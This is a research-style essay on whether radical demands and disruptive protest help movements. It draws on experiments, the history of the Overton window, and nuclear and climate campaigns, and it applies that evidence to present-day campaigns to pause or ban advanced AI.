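Public opinion on punishment depended heavily on the question. In February 2022, just before Just Stop Oil became well known, 35 percent of people told YouGov that the policing of protests was not strict enough, and 16 percent said it was too strict. In the same survey, 63 percent supported making tactics such as road blocking a crime. But when the 2023 survey asked how courts should punish people for a non-violent protest such as blocking a road, prison was less popular:

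| Preferred punishment | Share |
|---|---|
| None, or a minor one | 39% |
| Prison | 29% |
| Something in between, such as a large fine or community service | 25% |

The researchers asked this before they mentioned Just Stop Oil, so that opinions of the group would not affect the answers. In 2024, YouGov asked about the prison terms that the group's members had received, and a majority approved. The surveys were a year apart, and the second concerned a blockade that had affected far more people than a single closed road. Even so, many people who would not jail protesters in general were probably willing to jail members of Just Stop Oil.

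That made repression easier for politicians, and the powers apply to all protests, including those by groups that never blocked a road. Berglund and colleagues call Just Stop Oil "possibly" or "somewhat" counterproductive in this respect, though they hold the government and the press mainly responsible. The Labour government that adopted the group's policy on licences has kept both laws.

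## Whether radical demands shift what the public accepts

Campaigners often defend an unpopular demand by saying it moves the Overton window, the range of policies a politician can safely support. Psychologists have tested part of this idea. In most of their experiments, violent or destructive protesters made peaceful groups in the same movement slightly more popular. Radical demands had little or no such effect, but few researchers have tested whether a proposed ban makes people more willing to accept a limit.

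### Joseph Overton's window

Joseph Overton was a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a libertarian think tank in Michigan. His colleague Joseph Lehman, later the centre's president, recalls hearing the idea now called the Overton window from him in the mid-1990s. Lehman told On the Media's *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy* that it began as a fundraising aid. A think tank can't vote on laws, so the centre had to explain to donors how it could affect them.

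Overton planned a brochure with a sliding plastic window, according to *Where the 'Overton Window' Came to Life*, an article on the centre's own news site, Michigan Capitol Confidential. In his sketch, the window showed only part of a scale from 0 to 100, such as 30 to 60. Anyone who wanted a 20 percent tax rate would first have to move the window to include it.

The scale ran vertically from less freedom to more, so that readers would not confuse it with the left-right spectrum. In the centre's education example, compulsory indoctrination was at the bottom and having no government schools was at the top. A choice between public schools was inside the window, and vouchers for private tuition were just outside it.

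Overton called his idea the "window of political possibilities", and the centre began teaching it to other think tanks in 1998. He died in a plane crash in 2003, and Lehman then named the window after him. Russell (2006) wrote the centre's first article about it for general readers. The commentator Joshua Treviño later suggested six degrees of acceptance, which Mises Wire lists as unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular and policy. A policy moves up Treviño's scale as people get used to it, whereas on Overton's scale the policy stays where it is and the window moves.

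### Persuasion and contrast

People now use the term "Overton window" for two different claims. Overton and Lehman's claim was about persuasion. For example, a think tank argues for school vouchers until enough voters agree, and politicians then find it safe to support them. Lehman wrote that support may come "years later".

The other claim is that an extreme proposal makes a lesser one look mild. In the broadcaster Glenn Beck's 2010 thriller *The Overton Window*, a character describes placing a "false extreme" at each end of a debate to make the middle look moderate. The television presenter Rachel Maddow explained the Overton window in a similar way in 2015. Lehman told On the Media that this is a misunderstanding and that the window is "not a negotiating technique".

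Some activists have made radical demands in order to shift what the public accepts. In 2018 Sean McElwee, who was campaigning to abolish the American immigration enforcement agency ICE, said that once Democrats accepted abolition, he would also demand reparations for the people ICE had detained. If reparations became a centrist position, he would look for a more radical demand. He added that none of this would work without organised people in the streets.

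If radical demands work through persuasion, support for the radical proposal should rise, perhaps slowly. If they work through contrast with milder ones, support for a milder proposal should rise as soon as people compare the two, even if the radical one stays as unpopular as ever.

### Separating agenda from tactics

Most experiments have tested for contrast between groups rather than between policies. The two experiments by Simpson and colleagues are the most informative about demands because they varied a group's agenda and its tactics separately.

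Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first had either a moderate or a radical agenda and used either moderate or radical tactics, which made four versions. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate.

In the climate experiment, which had 1,656 participants, the first group was called Climate Action Today. Its moderate agenda was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, and its radical agenda was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The second group, Global Warming Warning, educated the public, lobbied governments and demonstrated peacefully. Average support for this second group, out of 100, was:

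| Climate Action Today's agenda | With peaceful tactics | With radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| End fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End all fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Across both agendas, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 69.3 to 73.2. They also raised people's average willingness to sign the moderates' petition or attend their event from 48.9 to 53.1. The radical agenda changed support by about half a point, which could easily be chance.

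The other experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants. The first activist group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. When its tactics were radical, its members blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks. These tactics raised support for a second, peaceful group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The radical agenda made people identify a little more with the peaceful group but did not significantly change their support for it.

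Radicalism of either kind cost the radical group support in both experiments. The animal rights figures show how much:

| | Moderate version | Radical version |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the first group, by agenda | 4.46 | 2.53 |
| Support for the first group, by tactics | 3.94 | 2.99 |

The demand to end meat-eating thus cost the group about twice as much support as its methods did, and gained the moderates almost nothing.

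Radical tactics seem to have helped the moderates by making the moderates' methods look less radical. Participants in the climate experiment rated Global Warming Warning's methods as less radical after reading about stone-throwing, and they identified with the group more. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats. Simpson and colleagues suspect that agendas matter less than tactics because the public trusts actions more than mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good.

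### What the experiments leave open about demands

For a campaign that asks for a ban but protests peacefully, the relevant comparison is between the two versions in which Climate Action Today held marches. Support for the moderates was 70.2 when the group wanted to end fossil fuels within a year and 68.4 when it allowed 15 years. If equal numbers of people read each version, the margin of error on this difference is nearly four points either way. The true effect of the demand could therefore be zero, or as large as the effect of radical tactics.

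Global Warming Warning also had no timetable. It wanted to inform people and help communities manage their infrastructure and natural resources, so the experiment couldn't test whether the one-year deadline made a later one look reasonable. The animal rights experiment had the same limitation, because its moderate group mainly wanted to raise awareness of cruelty. Both experiments tested whether a radical demand improves a moderate group's reputation, not whether it makes a smaller version of the demand more acceptable.

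Simpson and colleagues warn that reading about the two groups in quick succession may also have encouraged participants to contrast them. After a longer gap, participants might remember only that the movement included people who threw stones, and think less of the moderates as a result. The climate experiment hinted at this, because the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative once the researchers allowed for how popular participants thought the moderates were. However, the contrast appeared even though participants answered the same questions about both groups, which would normally pull the two sets of ratings together.

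### How large the effect of tactics is

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar experiments, designed before Simpson and colleagues published theirs. In the first, British participants read about two groups campaigning against a university's decision to serve less sustainable food. Support for a peaceful group was 3.36 out of 7 when the other group was also peaceful, and 4.12 when the other harassed people and injured a security guard.

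The second experiment was about fracking in the United States. The moderates' gain was too small to be significant overall, though they did gain among participants who were already worried about the environment. The radicals lost support. A group that rioted and vandalised the mayor's house scored 2.70 when the whole movement was violent, but 1.91 when there was a peaceful group beside it. The article said the two groups had once been one, and Dasch and colleagues think this may explain why the results differed from those in Britain.

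Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with Americans and found almost no gain. The five results are easier to compare in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers varied:

| Experiment | People in the comparison | Moderates' gain from a radical flank, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 |
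| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 319 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 305 | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Kane | 127 | 0.03 (not significant) |

The average effect, weighted by sample size, is about 0.17, or a little under five points on a 100-point scale like the one in the climate experiment. Kane's sample was too small to rule out an effect of that size, but it suggests that 0.50 was too high. All five results are for radical tactics rather than radical demands. Dasch and colleagues gave all their groups the same demands and varied only how radical their methods were.

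### What happens to the cause

A moderate group could gain members while the policy it wants loses support. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. People supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property. Their dislike of these actions also reduced their support for the movement's central cause.

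The loss of support for the movement fits the 2022 experiments, which Willer and Feinberg also worked on and which again showed that extreme tactics hurt the group that used them. In those experiments, however, participants could support a moderate group instead. The results on support for the cause are harder to reconcile. Simpson and colleagues found no drop in support for climate policies after people read about radical tactics, and no change in how likely people were to eat less meat. In a British experiment with 511 people, described by Anthropocene, reading about a blockade with spray paint increased concern about climate change. Climate change may be unusual because many people already have a view on it that does not depend on who is protesting.

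In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) tested support for a specific policy. They gave 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In some versions, an environmental scientist endorsed or joined the protest. Participants then said whether the United States should expand offshore drilling, a question on which Americans are about evenly divided.

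Participants supported the activists much less after reading about civil disobedience than after reading about the legal march, but their views on drilling were about the same. The data were about eight times as likely if the type of protest had no effect on those views as if it had one. The scientist's involvement did not change views on drilling or reduce trust in environmental scientists. Participants could also donate part of a possible $100 prize to a climate group, and they gave slightly more after reading about the legal march.

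Every version of the article described a protest with the same demand, so the experiment cannot show whether hearing the demand changed anyone's mind. It is better evidence against the common fear that disruptive tactics turn people against the policy itself, at least after reading a single article.

Chamberlain and Madsen reviewed the research on radical flanks in 2025. According to the University of Hamburg's summary, they found that radical groups usually either help or hurt moderates. Many of the studies found that radicals helped. Radicals could help even if the public disliked them, but only if the public understood their concerns and felt that they had not crossed a moral line. Violence made radicals more likely to hurt moderates.

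That last finding conflicts with the experiments, in which moderates gained support when they appeared alongside people who threw stones or injured a guard. This may be because the experiments didn't reproduce the hostile coverage that follows real violence. Null results may also be scarce partly because journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect.

### Who funded the civil rights movement

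Haines studied donations to seven civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, ranking the organisations from moderate to radical. The National Urban League was at the moderate end, followed by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) were at the radical end.

According to Morgan's review, the moderates' income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income grew dramatically in the 1960s. The income of CORE and SNCC fell after 1965, which fits Haines's view that the radicals had driven donors towards the moderates.

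The records of one large donor partly support Haines. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Ford Foundation raised the share of its domestic grants relating to African Americans from 2.5 percent in 1965 to 40 percent in 1970. Greater Diversity's *Funding a Social Movement* reports that the largest grants went to the Urban League and the NAACP. One Ford official said the foundation favoured "rational" and "constructive" programmes over "the man in the street". A donor who reasons this way is comparing moderates with radicals, as his theory predicts.

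But Ford also had new leaders in those years, and some of its staff were already pressing it to do more for racial justice, so it might have given much of the money anyway. Haines's figures also leave out the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, two of the groups whose growing appeal he thought had frightened donors and officials. And CORE and SNCC became more radical in their aims, language and methods at about the same time, so we can't tell from the funding data which of these changes donors were reacting to.

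### Policies judged beside other policies

Research on shopping and persuasion comes closer to the claim about extreme proposals, because participants judge options or requests instead of groups. Shoppers often choose the middle option, which marketing researchers call the compromise effect. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) offered people two cameras, priced at about $170 and $240, and half chose each one. When they added a third camera at about $470, 57 percent chose the $240 camera and 22 percent chose the cheapest.

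By analogy, proposing a ban on AI could make limits the middle option between a ban and doing nothing. But voters can reject every proposal, while the shoppers had to pick a camera, and a campaign for limits most needs to win over the people who want nothing done. About a fifth of the shoppers chose the most expensive camera, so an extreme option can also take some support from the moderate one.

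People are sometimes more likely to agree to a small request after refusing a large one. Cialdini and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance*, asked students to spend two hours a week for two years counselling young offenders. When the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon. Half agreed, compared with 17 percent of students who heard only the second request.

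Two other results suggest that contrast was not the main reason. When students heard about the larger task before the smaller request, 25 percent agreed, not significantly more than the 17 percent who agreed without hearing about it. In a second experiment, 56 percent agreed when the person they had refused made the smaller request, but only 11 percent when someone else did. The students seem to have been returning a concession. If politics works in the same way, a campaign that demands a ban and then settles for a limit may benefit from its first demand. A separate moderate group would not benefit, because it has conceded nothing. However, each group had only about 20 students, and doing a favour for a stranger is not much like voting on a law.

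Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) tested how a milder policy affects support for a bolder one in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*. Support for a carbon tax fell when people could also choose a much milder measure, which enrolled households in green electricity unless they opted out. The effect shrank when people learned how little the milder measure would achieve. A moderate proposal can therefore draw support away from a bolder one by offering an easier alternative. The study did not test the tax alongside a more drastic measure, such as a ban on fossil fuels, so it does not show whether a ban would make the tax more popular.

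### The case against extreme proposals

The American writer Matthew Yglesias accepts the persuasion claim but calls the contrast claim a "mutant" version of it. In Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, he argues that the contrast claim gives activists an excuse for bad ideas and lets their allies avoid awkward arguments. Someone who wants a $15 minimum wage can ignore a colleague who demands $50, on the theory that the higher demand helps.

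Yglesias accepts that a radical demand sometimes makes a milder one look moderate by contrast. Joe Biden's 2020 health plan would have looked aggressively liberal in 2012, but it seemed moderate after Bernie Sanders had campaigned for the government to insure everyone. Yglesias thinks this worked because Sanders's idea was reasonable in itself, and other countries already had such systems. He also distinguishes contrast from bargaining. Legislators often weaken an ambitious housing bill to pass it, but they bargain only if they think the basic idea makes sense.

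His main objection is that extreme proposals cause a backlash. He says that activists who wanted to abolish the police led Democratic leaders to avoid the subject of police reform, and that Trump's harshness on immigration increased support for it. Both would be examples of assimilation, in which an extreme position makes a milder one less acceptable.

These examples have other explanations. Murders in the United States rose by almost 30 percent in 2020, which would have made it harder to win support for police reform whatever activists said. The House still passed a police reform bill in March 2021, though negotiations in the Senate collapsed that September. Public opinion on immigration seems to move against whoever is president. Gallup found that 55 percent of Americans wanted less immigration in 2024, under Biden, but only 30 percent in 2025, after Trump returned to office. Yglesias's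 cases show that extreme demands do not reliably help moderates, but they are no better as evidence of cause than the success stories he criticises.

### Whether short experiments miss slow change

Defenders of radical campaigns reply that experiments miss most of such campaigns' effects. James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab, points out in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that experimenters show every participant the protest, whether moderate or radical. Outside experiments, far more people hear about soup thrown at a Van Gogh than about a peaceful march. A radical protest might therefore do more good in total even if it persuades a smaller share of the people who hear about it.

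This is a fair criticism of comparisons between radical and moderate protests, but it works only if hearing about a radical protest does some good compared with hearing about none. If the average effect is negative, more publicity does more harm. In Kenward and Brick's Extinction Rebellion experiment, the BBC report and newspaper article shown to participants did not raise average concern about the environment, so Ozden's condition may not always hold.

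A second reply is that the important changes happen slowly, among politicians, journalists and experts, whom researchers rarely recruit for online surveys. For example, almost no politician would have supported same-sex marriage when writers such as Andrew Sullivan began to argue for it, and it took more than 20 years to become law across the United States. A ten-minute experiment in 1991 would probably have found no effect of their arguments.

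But that was persuasion, which Yglesias also believes in, using the same example. The reply helps the contrast claim less. If an extreme proposal makes a lesser one look mild, people should see the difference as soon as they compare the two, so a short experiment is a reasonable test. Contrast might still influence officials more than the public, because officials have to choose between competing demands. The newspaper study of the divestment campaign covered more than four years of elite debate, but it could not separate the campaign's influence from that of other events.

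The Mackinac Center's own record has the same problem. Overton proposed private prisons and more school choice, and Michigan later adopted both. Laura Marsh, who wrote about the window for the *New Republic*, told On the Media that it would be "kind of absurd" to say he had achieved this by himself. Betsy DeVos, a leading advocate of school choice, was also very active in the state's politics.

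## What the eight cases have in common and where they differ

Only the German campaign has got the complete stop it demanded, after four decades. Most of the other campaigns were followed by smaller changes. The table measures time from the year each demand became prominent and lists what followed, whether or not the demand caused it.

| Campaign | Demand | What moderates wanted | What followed | Years | Has it lasted? |
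|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban (1957) | No nuclear tests | Much the same, by negotiation | Partial treaty in 1963, full treaty in 1996 | 6 and 39 | Yes in the atmosphere, but the full treaty is not in force |
| Freeze (1980) | US and Soviet halt to testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons | SALT II, or reductions first | No freeze, but milder language and earlier arms talks | 2 | No treaty now limits the two countries' long-range weapons |
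| Nuclear abolition (1958) | British disarmament, then no missiles in Europe, then a worldwide ban | Negotiated reductions | Britain kept its weapons; missile treaty in 1987; ban treaty in 2017 | 8 for the missiles, 10 for the ban | Missile treaty ended in 2019; no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban |
| German nuclear exit (1983) | Immediate end to nuclear power | Gradual exit | Exit law in 2002, last closures in 2023 | 19 and 40 | Yes, though opinion has turned |
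| 1.5 °C (2009) | Warming below 1.5 °C | 2 °C | Secondary goal in the Paris Agreement, 2015 | 6 | The goal stands, but the world will exceed it |
| Divestment (2012) | Most fossil fuels left in the ground | Carbon tax or cap | Keystone XL cancelled in 2021, COP28 wording in 2023 | 9 and 11 | Partly |
| Extinction Rebellion (2018) | Net zero by 2025 | Net zero by 2045 or 2050 | Emergency motion and 2050 law, 2019 | Under 1 | The law stands, but the consensus has gone |
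| Just Stop Oil (2022) | No new oil, gas or coal licences | Much the same, by lawful means | Bill to ban new oil and gas exploration licences, 2026 | 4 | Not yet law |

The quickest results are among the hardest to credit to the campaigns, since a government can act within months of a protest partly because it was already preparing to. Britain's government had asked for advice on net zero before Extinction Rebellion launched, and Labour was turning against new oilfields before Just Stop Oil existed.

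### Popular support

Public support was not enough to guarantee a complete stop, and it was not always necessary. Large majorities of Americans supported the test moratorium and later the freeze, but the government resumed testing and never adopted a freeze. Germany, by contrast, closed its last reactors even though most people thought this was a mistake. Labour lost in 1983 with an unpopular policy on nuclear weapons, but it won in 2024 with a licence ban that more people had opposed than supported a year earlier.

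Support also tended to fall when people had to consider costs or objections. This happened with the freeze, net zero by 2025 and, in the United States, the nuclear ban treaty, but in Japan arguments against the treaty hardly changed opinion.

### Reciprocal and one-sided demands

The demands for a test ban, a freeze and the removal of missiles from Europe applied to both sides in the Cold War. CND's demand that Britain disarm alone was much less popular. A reciprocal demand answers the objection that a rival will gain an advantage, but it also gives the rival a veto, so campaigners could win over their own government and still need Moscow's agreement.

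Demands that a country act alone did better in energy policy. Germany gave up nuclear power while France kept it, and Britain adopted its net zero law without waiting for China. These decisions could raise prices or eliminate jobs, but they did not leave the country open to attack, as voters feared unilateral disarmament would. Their weakness was that other countries could keep emitting, or produce the oil that Britain did not.

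The 1.5 °C limit was reciprocal only in form. Almost every government accepted it, but each wrote its own plan for cutting emissions, so no country's promise depended on another's. This made the agreement easier to reach but did little to ensure that governments kept to it.

### Who took up the demand

A demand had the best chance when the people who adopted it held power or had something to trade for it. The German Greens had seats that the Social Democrats needed, and the island states had votes at a conference that decided by consensus. Labour could turn the licence ban into a bill only after it won an election. By contrast, Labour in 1983 and the Democrats in 1984 adopted campaigners' demands in opposition and then lost their elections.

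Cortright notes that the freeze campaign had warned in its original strategy document against entering national politics too early. The historian Henry Maar thinks the Democrats' defeat did the campaign "irreparable damage", while Cortright replies that activists later won votes in Congress against nuclear testing. Both can be right, because the later victories concerned one part of the freeze and came after the campaign had passed its peak.

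Two cases fit the pattern badly. The House of Representatives endorsed the freeze and then funded the MX missile, so support from people in power can be nominal. A Conservative government passed the net zero law without accepting Extinction Rebellion's date. The pattern is also partly circular, because parties prefer to adopt demands they expect to be able to carry out.

A new government can also reverse a decision. American presidents rejected, approved and again rejected Keystone XL within six years. Germany's exit from nuclear power has been harder to undo because the utilities have dismantled so much equipment. But physical destruction doesn't guarantee that a policy will last. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their medium-range missiles, and the treaty that required it still collapsed.

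### Shocks and scheduled openings

Fukushima changed German policy within days, and the Cuban missile crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to limit nuclear tests. German campaigners were better placed to use Fukushima than they had been to use Chernobyl, because by 2011 they had a party that had governed and an earlier law to phase out nuclear power that the country could return to.

Other shocks hurt the campaigns, including the shooting down of an American spy plane in 1960 and of a South Korean airliner in 1983, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran. A crisis draws attention to a problem, but it can also make a government less willing to give anything up.

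The openings for the 1.5 °C limit and the British net zero law came from scheduled events rather than a disaster. These events were a scientific review, a treaty conference and a deadline for official advice. Campaigners could prepare for them, as the Marshall Islands' foreign minister did before Paris. Without such an opening, an issue can stay out of public view for years. Meyer describes nuclear weapons policy as mostly left to experts, with occasional periods when large movements take an interest.

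### Substitutes

Governments conceded more easily when they could get much of what they wanted in another way. The nuclear powers could test underground, and cheaper wind and solar power made net zero look affordable. Labour also offered "non-nuclear defence" as a substitute, but most voters preferred to keep the bomb. In the case of the freeze, the substitute helped the movement's opponents, because Reagan promised that a missile shield would provide safety without an agreement.

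A substitute can also defeat part of a ban's purpose. Underground tests let the arms race continue, and coal replaced much of Germany's lost nuclear power. The 1987 missile treaty is a partial exception because it eliminated a class of weapons without providing a replacement, though both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

### Gamson's 53 challenging groups

Eight well-known campaigns are too few to separate these influences. William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups offers a broader test of whether the size of a demand matters. He measured success in two ways: whether opponents accepted the group as a legitimate representative, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. This gave four possible outcomes:

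- full response: acceptance and new advantages
- co-optation: acceptance only
- preemption: new advantages only
- collapse: neither

According to *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter by Abigail Fuller, 58 percent of the groups won acceptance, new advantages or both. In another account of the study, Fuller reports that 49 percent won most or all of the advantages they sought, so about 9 percent won acceptance alone. The freeze campaign's experience in Congress resembles co-optation, because politicians welcomed the campaigners but gave them little. Extinction Rebellion's experience was closer to preemption, because ministers passed a climate law without acknowledging the group.

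Gamson found that groups with a single issue did better than those with several, and that groups trying to displace their opponents did worse. Giugni's literature review, *The outcomes of social movements* (1994), describes how other researchers reanalysed his data. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, found that groups threatening to replace or destroy established groups usually failed. The strongest predictors of success were, in order, avoiding that threat, having allies, avoiding internal splits, and having specific and limited goals.

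Demanding a complete stop is different from trying to displace an opponent. The test-ban campaign made a maximalist demand on a single issue, an end to all nuclear testing, but it did not try to replace the government or close every weapons laboratory. Leaving most fossil fuels in the ground would threaten the survival of many companies, so Gamson's result on displacement is more discouraging for the campaign to do so. The finding on specific and limited goals counts more directly against maximalist demands, but such goals were a weaker predictor than displacement.

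This evidence is limited, partly because trade unions made up much of the sample, and a strike for recognition is not much like a campaign for a treaty. Jack Goldstone also reanalysed the data and found that organisation and tactics made no difference, while national crises did. His result fits the German case better than it fits the Paris Agreement.

Experts do not seem to regard ambition as the main factor in a movement's success. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 120 academics ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption above ambitious goals, but their field has studied tactics much more than demands.

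### Protest, allies and public opinion

Berglund and colleagues cite the sociologist Paul Burstein's view that movements influence policy only through public opinion. In *Useless Protest*, Giugni (2007) tested that view, along with the ideas that protest changes policy by itself and that it works only when it coincides with support from allies or favourable public opinion.

He counted protests by the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times* from 1975 to 1995. He then compared each year's protests with changes a year later in environmental spending, nuclear power output, permits for new reactors and defence spending. He used Democratic seats in Congress and supportive statements by politicians to measure political allies.

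Protest alone did not move policy in the direction the protesters wanted, and there was no sign that it worked indirectly by changing public opinion. But ecology protests were followed by higher federal environmental spending when politicians also spoke up for the cause, and the link was stronger when public opinion was favourable too. Antinuclear protests were followed by lower nuclear output when public opinion was on their side.

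The peace movement had no such success. After its protests, politicians made more statements in favour of its goals, but defence spending also increased. This resembles the freeze, which changed Reagan's language much more than his weapons programme. The protests may not have caused the increases, since a military build-up can provoke protest one year and continue the next. Giugni explains the movement's failure by arguing that governments have less freedom in foreign policy and see national security as a core interest.

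Giugni's statistics are fragile. He had at most 20 yearly observations for each test and did not control for other influences. He reported 25 results for combinations of protest, allies and opinion. At the loosest threshold he used, two or three would look significant by chance. Six were significant, but one was in the wrong direction and several measured nearly the same thing. Defence spending is also a poor measure of success for campaigns that wanted treaties, and it would not reflect the end of American nuclear testing.

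Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, applied a different method to data from the United States, Italy and Switzerland. They looked for combinations of conditions that recurred before policy changed, and largely confirmed the earlier findings. Their data cover 30 periods of high or low protest. Counting the periods that were followed by a change in the movement's favour gives a more awkward picture:

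| Movement | After high protest | After low protest |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 3 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Antinuclear | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Peace | 1 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| All three | 5 of 14 | 6 of 16 |

Overall, favourable changes were about as common after periods of little protest as after periods of frequent protest. The ecology movement did better when it protested more, while the peace movement did worse. Peace protests often peak during military build-ups and wars, when governments are least likely to cut military spending. Some effects may also take longer than the two years the researchers allowed for military policy, so changes caused by earlier protests could be counted under a later period with little protest. The number of periods is so small that these results are only suggestive.

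### Harrison's estimates of what protest contributed

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, tried to put numbers on the influence of protest in several historical cases. Each range is an estimate of how many percentage points protest added to the probability of an outcome:

- Reagan's shift on arms control in the 1980s: 20 to 40
- the arms treaties that followed: 5 to 15
- Germany's nuclear exit: 10 to 30
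- Britain's 2019 climate policies: 40 to 70

Harrison acknowledges that the ranges are personal judgements, based on two to four hours of research per case and on having taken part in AI protests. No statistical model was used to produce them.

Harrison's original method also wrongly assumed that an outcome that happened had been certain to happen. It calculated the effect of protest by subtracting the probability of the outcome without protest from 100 percent. Suppose Germany had a 60 percent chance of leaving nuclear power without protests. By this method, the protests added 40 percentage points. But if the chance with protests was 70 percent, they added only 10 points, and if it was still 60 percent, they added nothing. The protests could even have lowered the chance to 50 percent, and Germany might still have left.

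After a reader pointed this out, Harrison redefined the measure as the probability with protests minus the probability without them. That is the right comparison, but it requires two guesses about history instead of one.

The answer also depends on how one defines the outcome and the protest. The protests of 2019 may have made it much more likely that Britain would have a net zero law by that June. They probably had much less effect on the chance of one by 2025, because the government was already moving towards it. The German range looks low if protest includes the movement that created the Greens, but more reasonable if it means only the demonstrations after Fukushima. All the ranges are for protest as a whole, so they do not show how much would have changed if the same people had asked for less.

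## Where the comparison with an AI ban fails

Campaigners who want to ban or halt advanced AI face obstacles that the eight earlier campaigns did not. AI is improving faster than campaigns have usually won concessions, inspectors can count chips but not algorithms, and many of the moderates work for companies whose work a ban would stop. Other differences matter less than they seem to, and a few help the campaigners.

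### What the campaigners ask for

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group founded in 2023, proposed to stop the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The pause would last until people knew how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. In 2026 PauseAI Global, the group's international federation, said it was demanding a pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding treaty. It sees the pause as a way to prevent catastrophe and says it would back a better way.

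Stop AI, an American civil disobedience group, wants a permanent ban. It also wants governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said developers should wait for scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe and controllable.

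Several people have worked out what a treaty might contain:

- *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty that would limit the computing power developers may use.
- Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes an international body to enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict some research.
- The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a milder treaty, under which countries would pause only if AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable.

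The newest demand came in a lawsuit on 12 November 2026, when four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Their filing, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of their own products and concludes that they "must be stopped".

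### Who cites the older campaigns

Stop AI takes Just Stop Oil as a model. It claims that Just Stop Oil pressured Parliament into ending new oil and gas licences with the help of far less than 1 percent of the population. Parliament had passed no such ban at the time, and Labour had turned against new oilfields before Just Stop Oil existed. Stop AI also aims to get 3.5 percent of Americans to join peaceful protests, a threshold it takes from research on overthrowing governments. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares Stop AI's approach with those of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. Harrison has estimated the influence of protest in cases that include the nuclear freeze and Germany's nuclear exit, and sees both as reasons for AI campaigners to be hopeful.

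People who want less than a ban also cite nuclear history. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared a speed limit on AI to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. His precedent is closer to SALT than to the freeze.

Others, including some people who work on AI policy, treat radical protest as a warning because they fear that extreme proposals will make the whole subject look unreasonable to busy politicians. PauseAI Global shares part of this worry. It holds protests but wants them to look peaceful and mainstream, and it refuses to ally with groups that it expects to encourage violence. It also thinks radical activists can usefully widen the range of policies the public will consider, so it hopes to benefit from a radical flank without being part of it.

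### Whether a modest rule is worth having

Partial gains in the nuclear and climate campaigns had some value of their own. The 1963 treaty reduced fallout even though testing continued underground, and each tenth of a degree of warming avoided prevents some harm.

Some advocates of an AI ban think modest rules would achieve much less. The organisers of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* March to Stop Superintelligence believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. If they are right, a rule that makes four companies careful but leaves a fifth alone would save nobody unless it delayed the fifth.

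This belief affects how much a radical flank effect is worth. Suppose that demanding a ban makes a modest safety law 10 percentage points more likely, and that the law would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 20 points. The demand then reduces the chance of catastrophe by two points:

0.10 × 20 = 2

If the law would reduce the chance by only one point, the demand reduces it by only a tenth of a point. These numbers are invented. The same arithmetic applies to a negative flank effect, in which demanding a ban makes the law less likely. People who think the law is nearly useless would then lose very little. The flank effect therefore matters most to people who expect modest rules to work. People who think it is extremely hard to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend have to judge the demand mainly by its chance of producing a ban.

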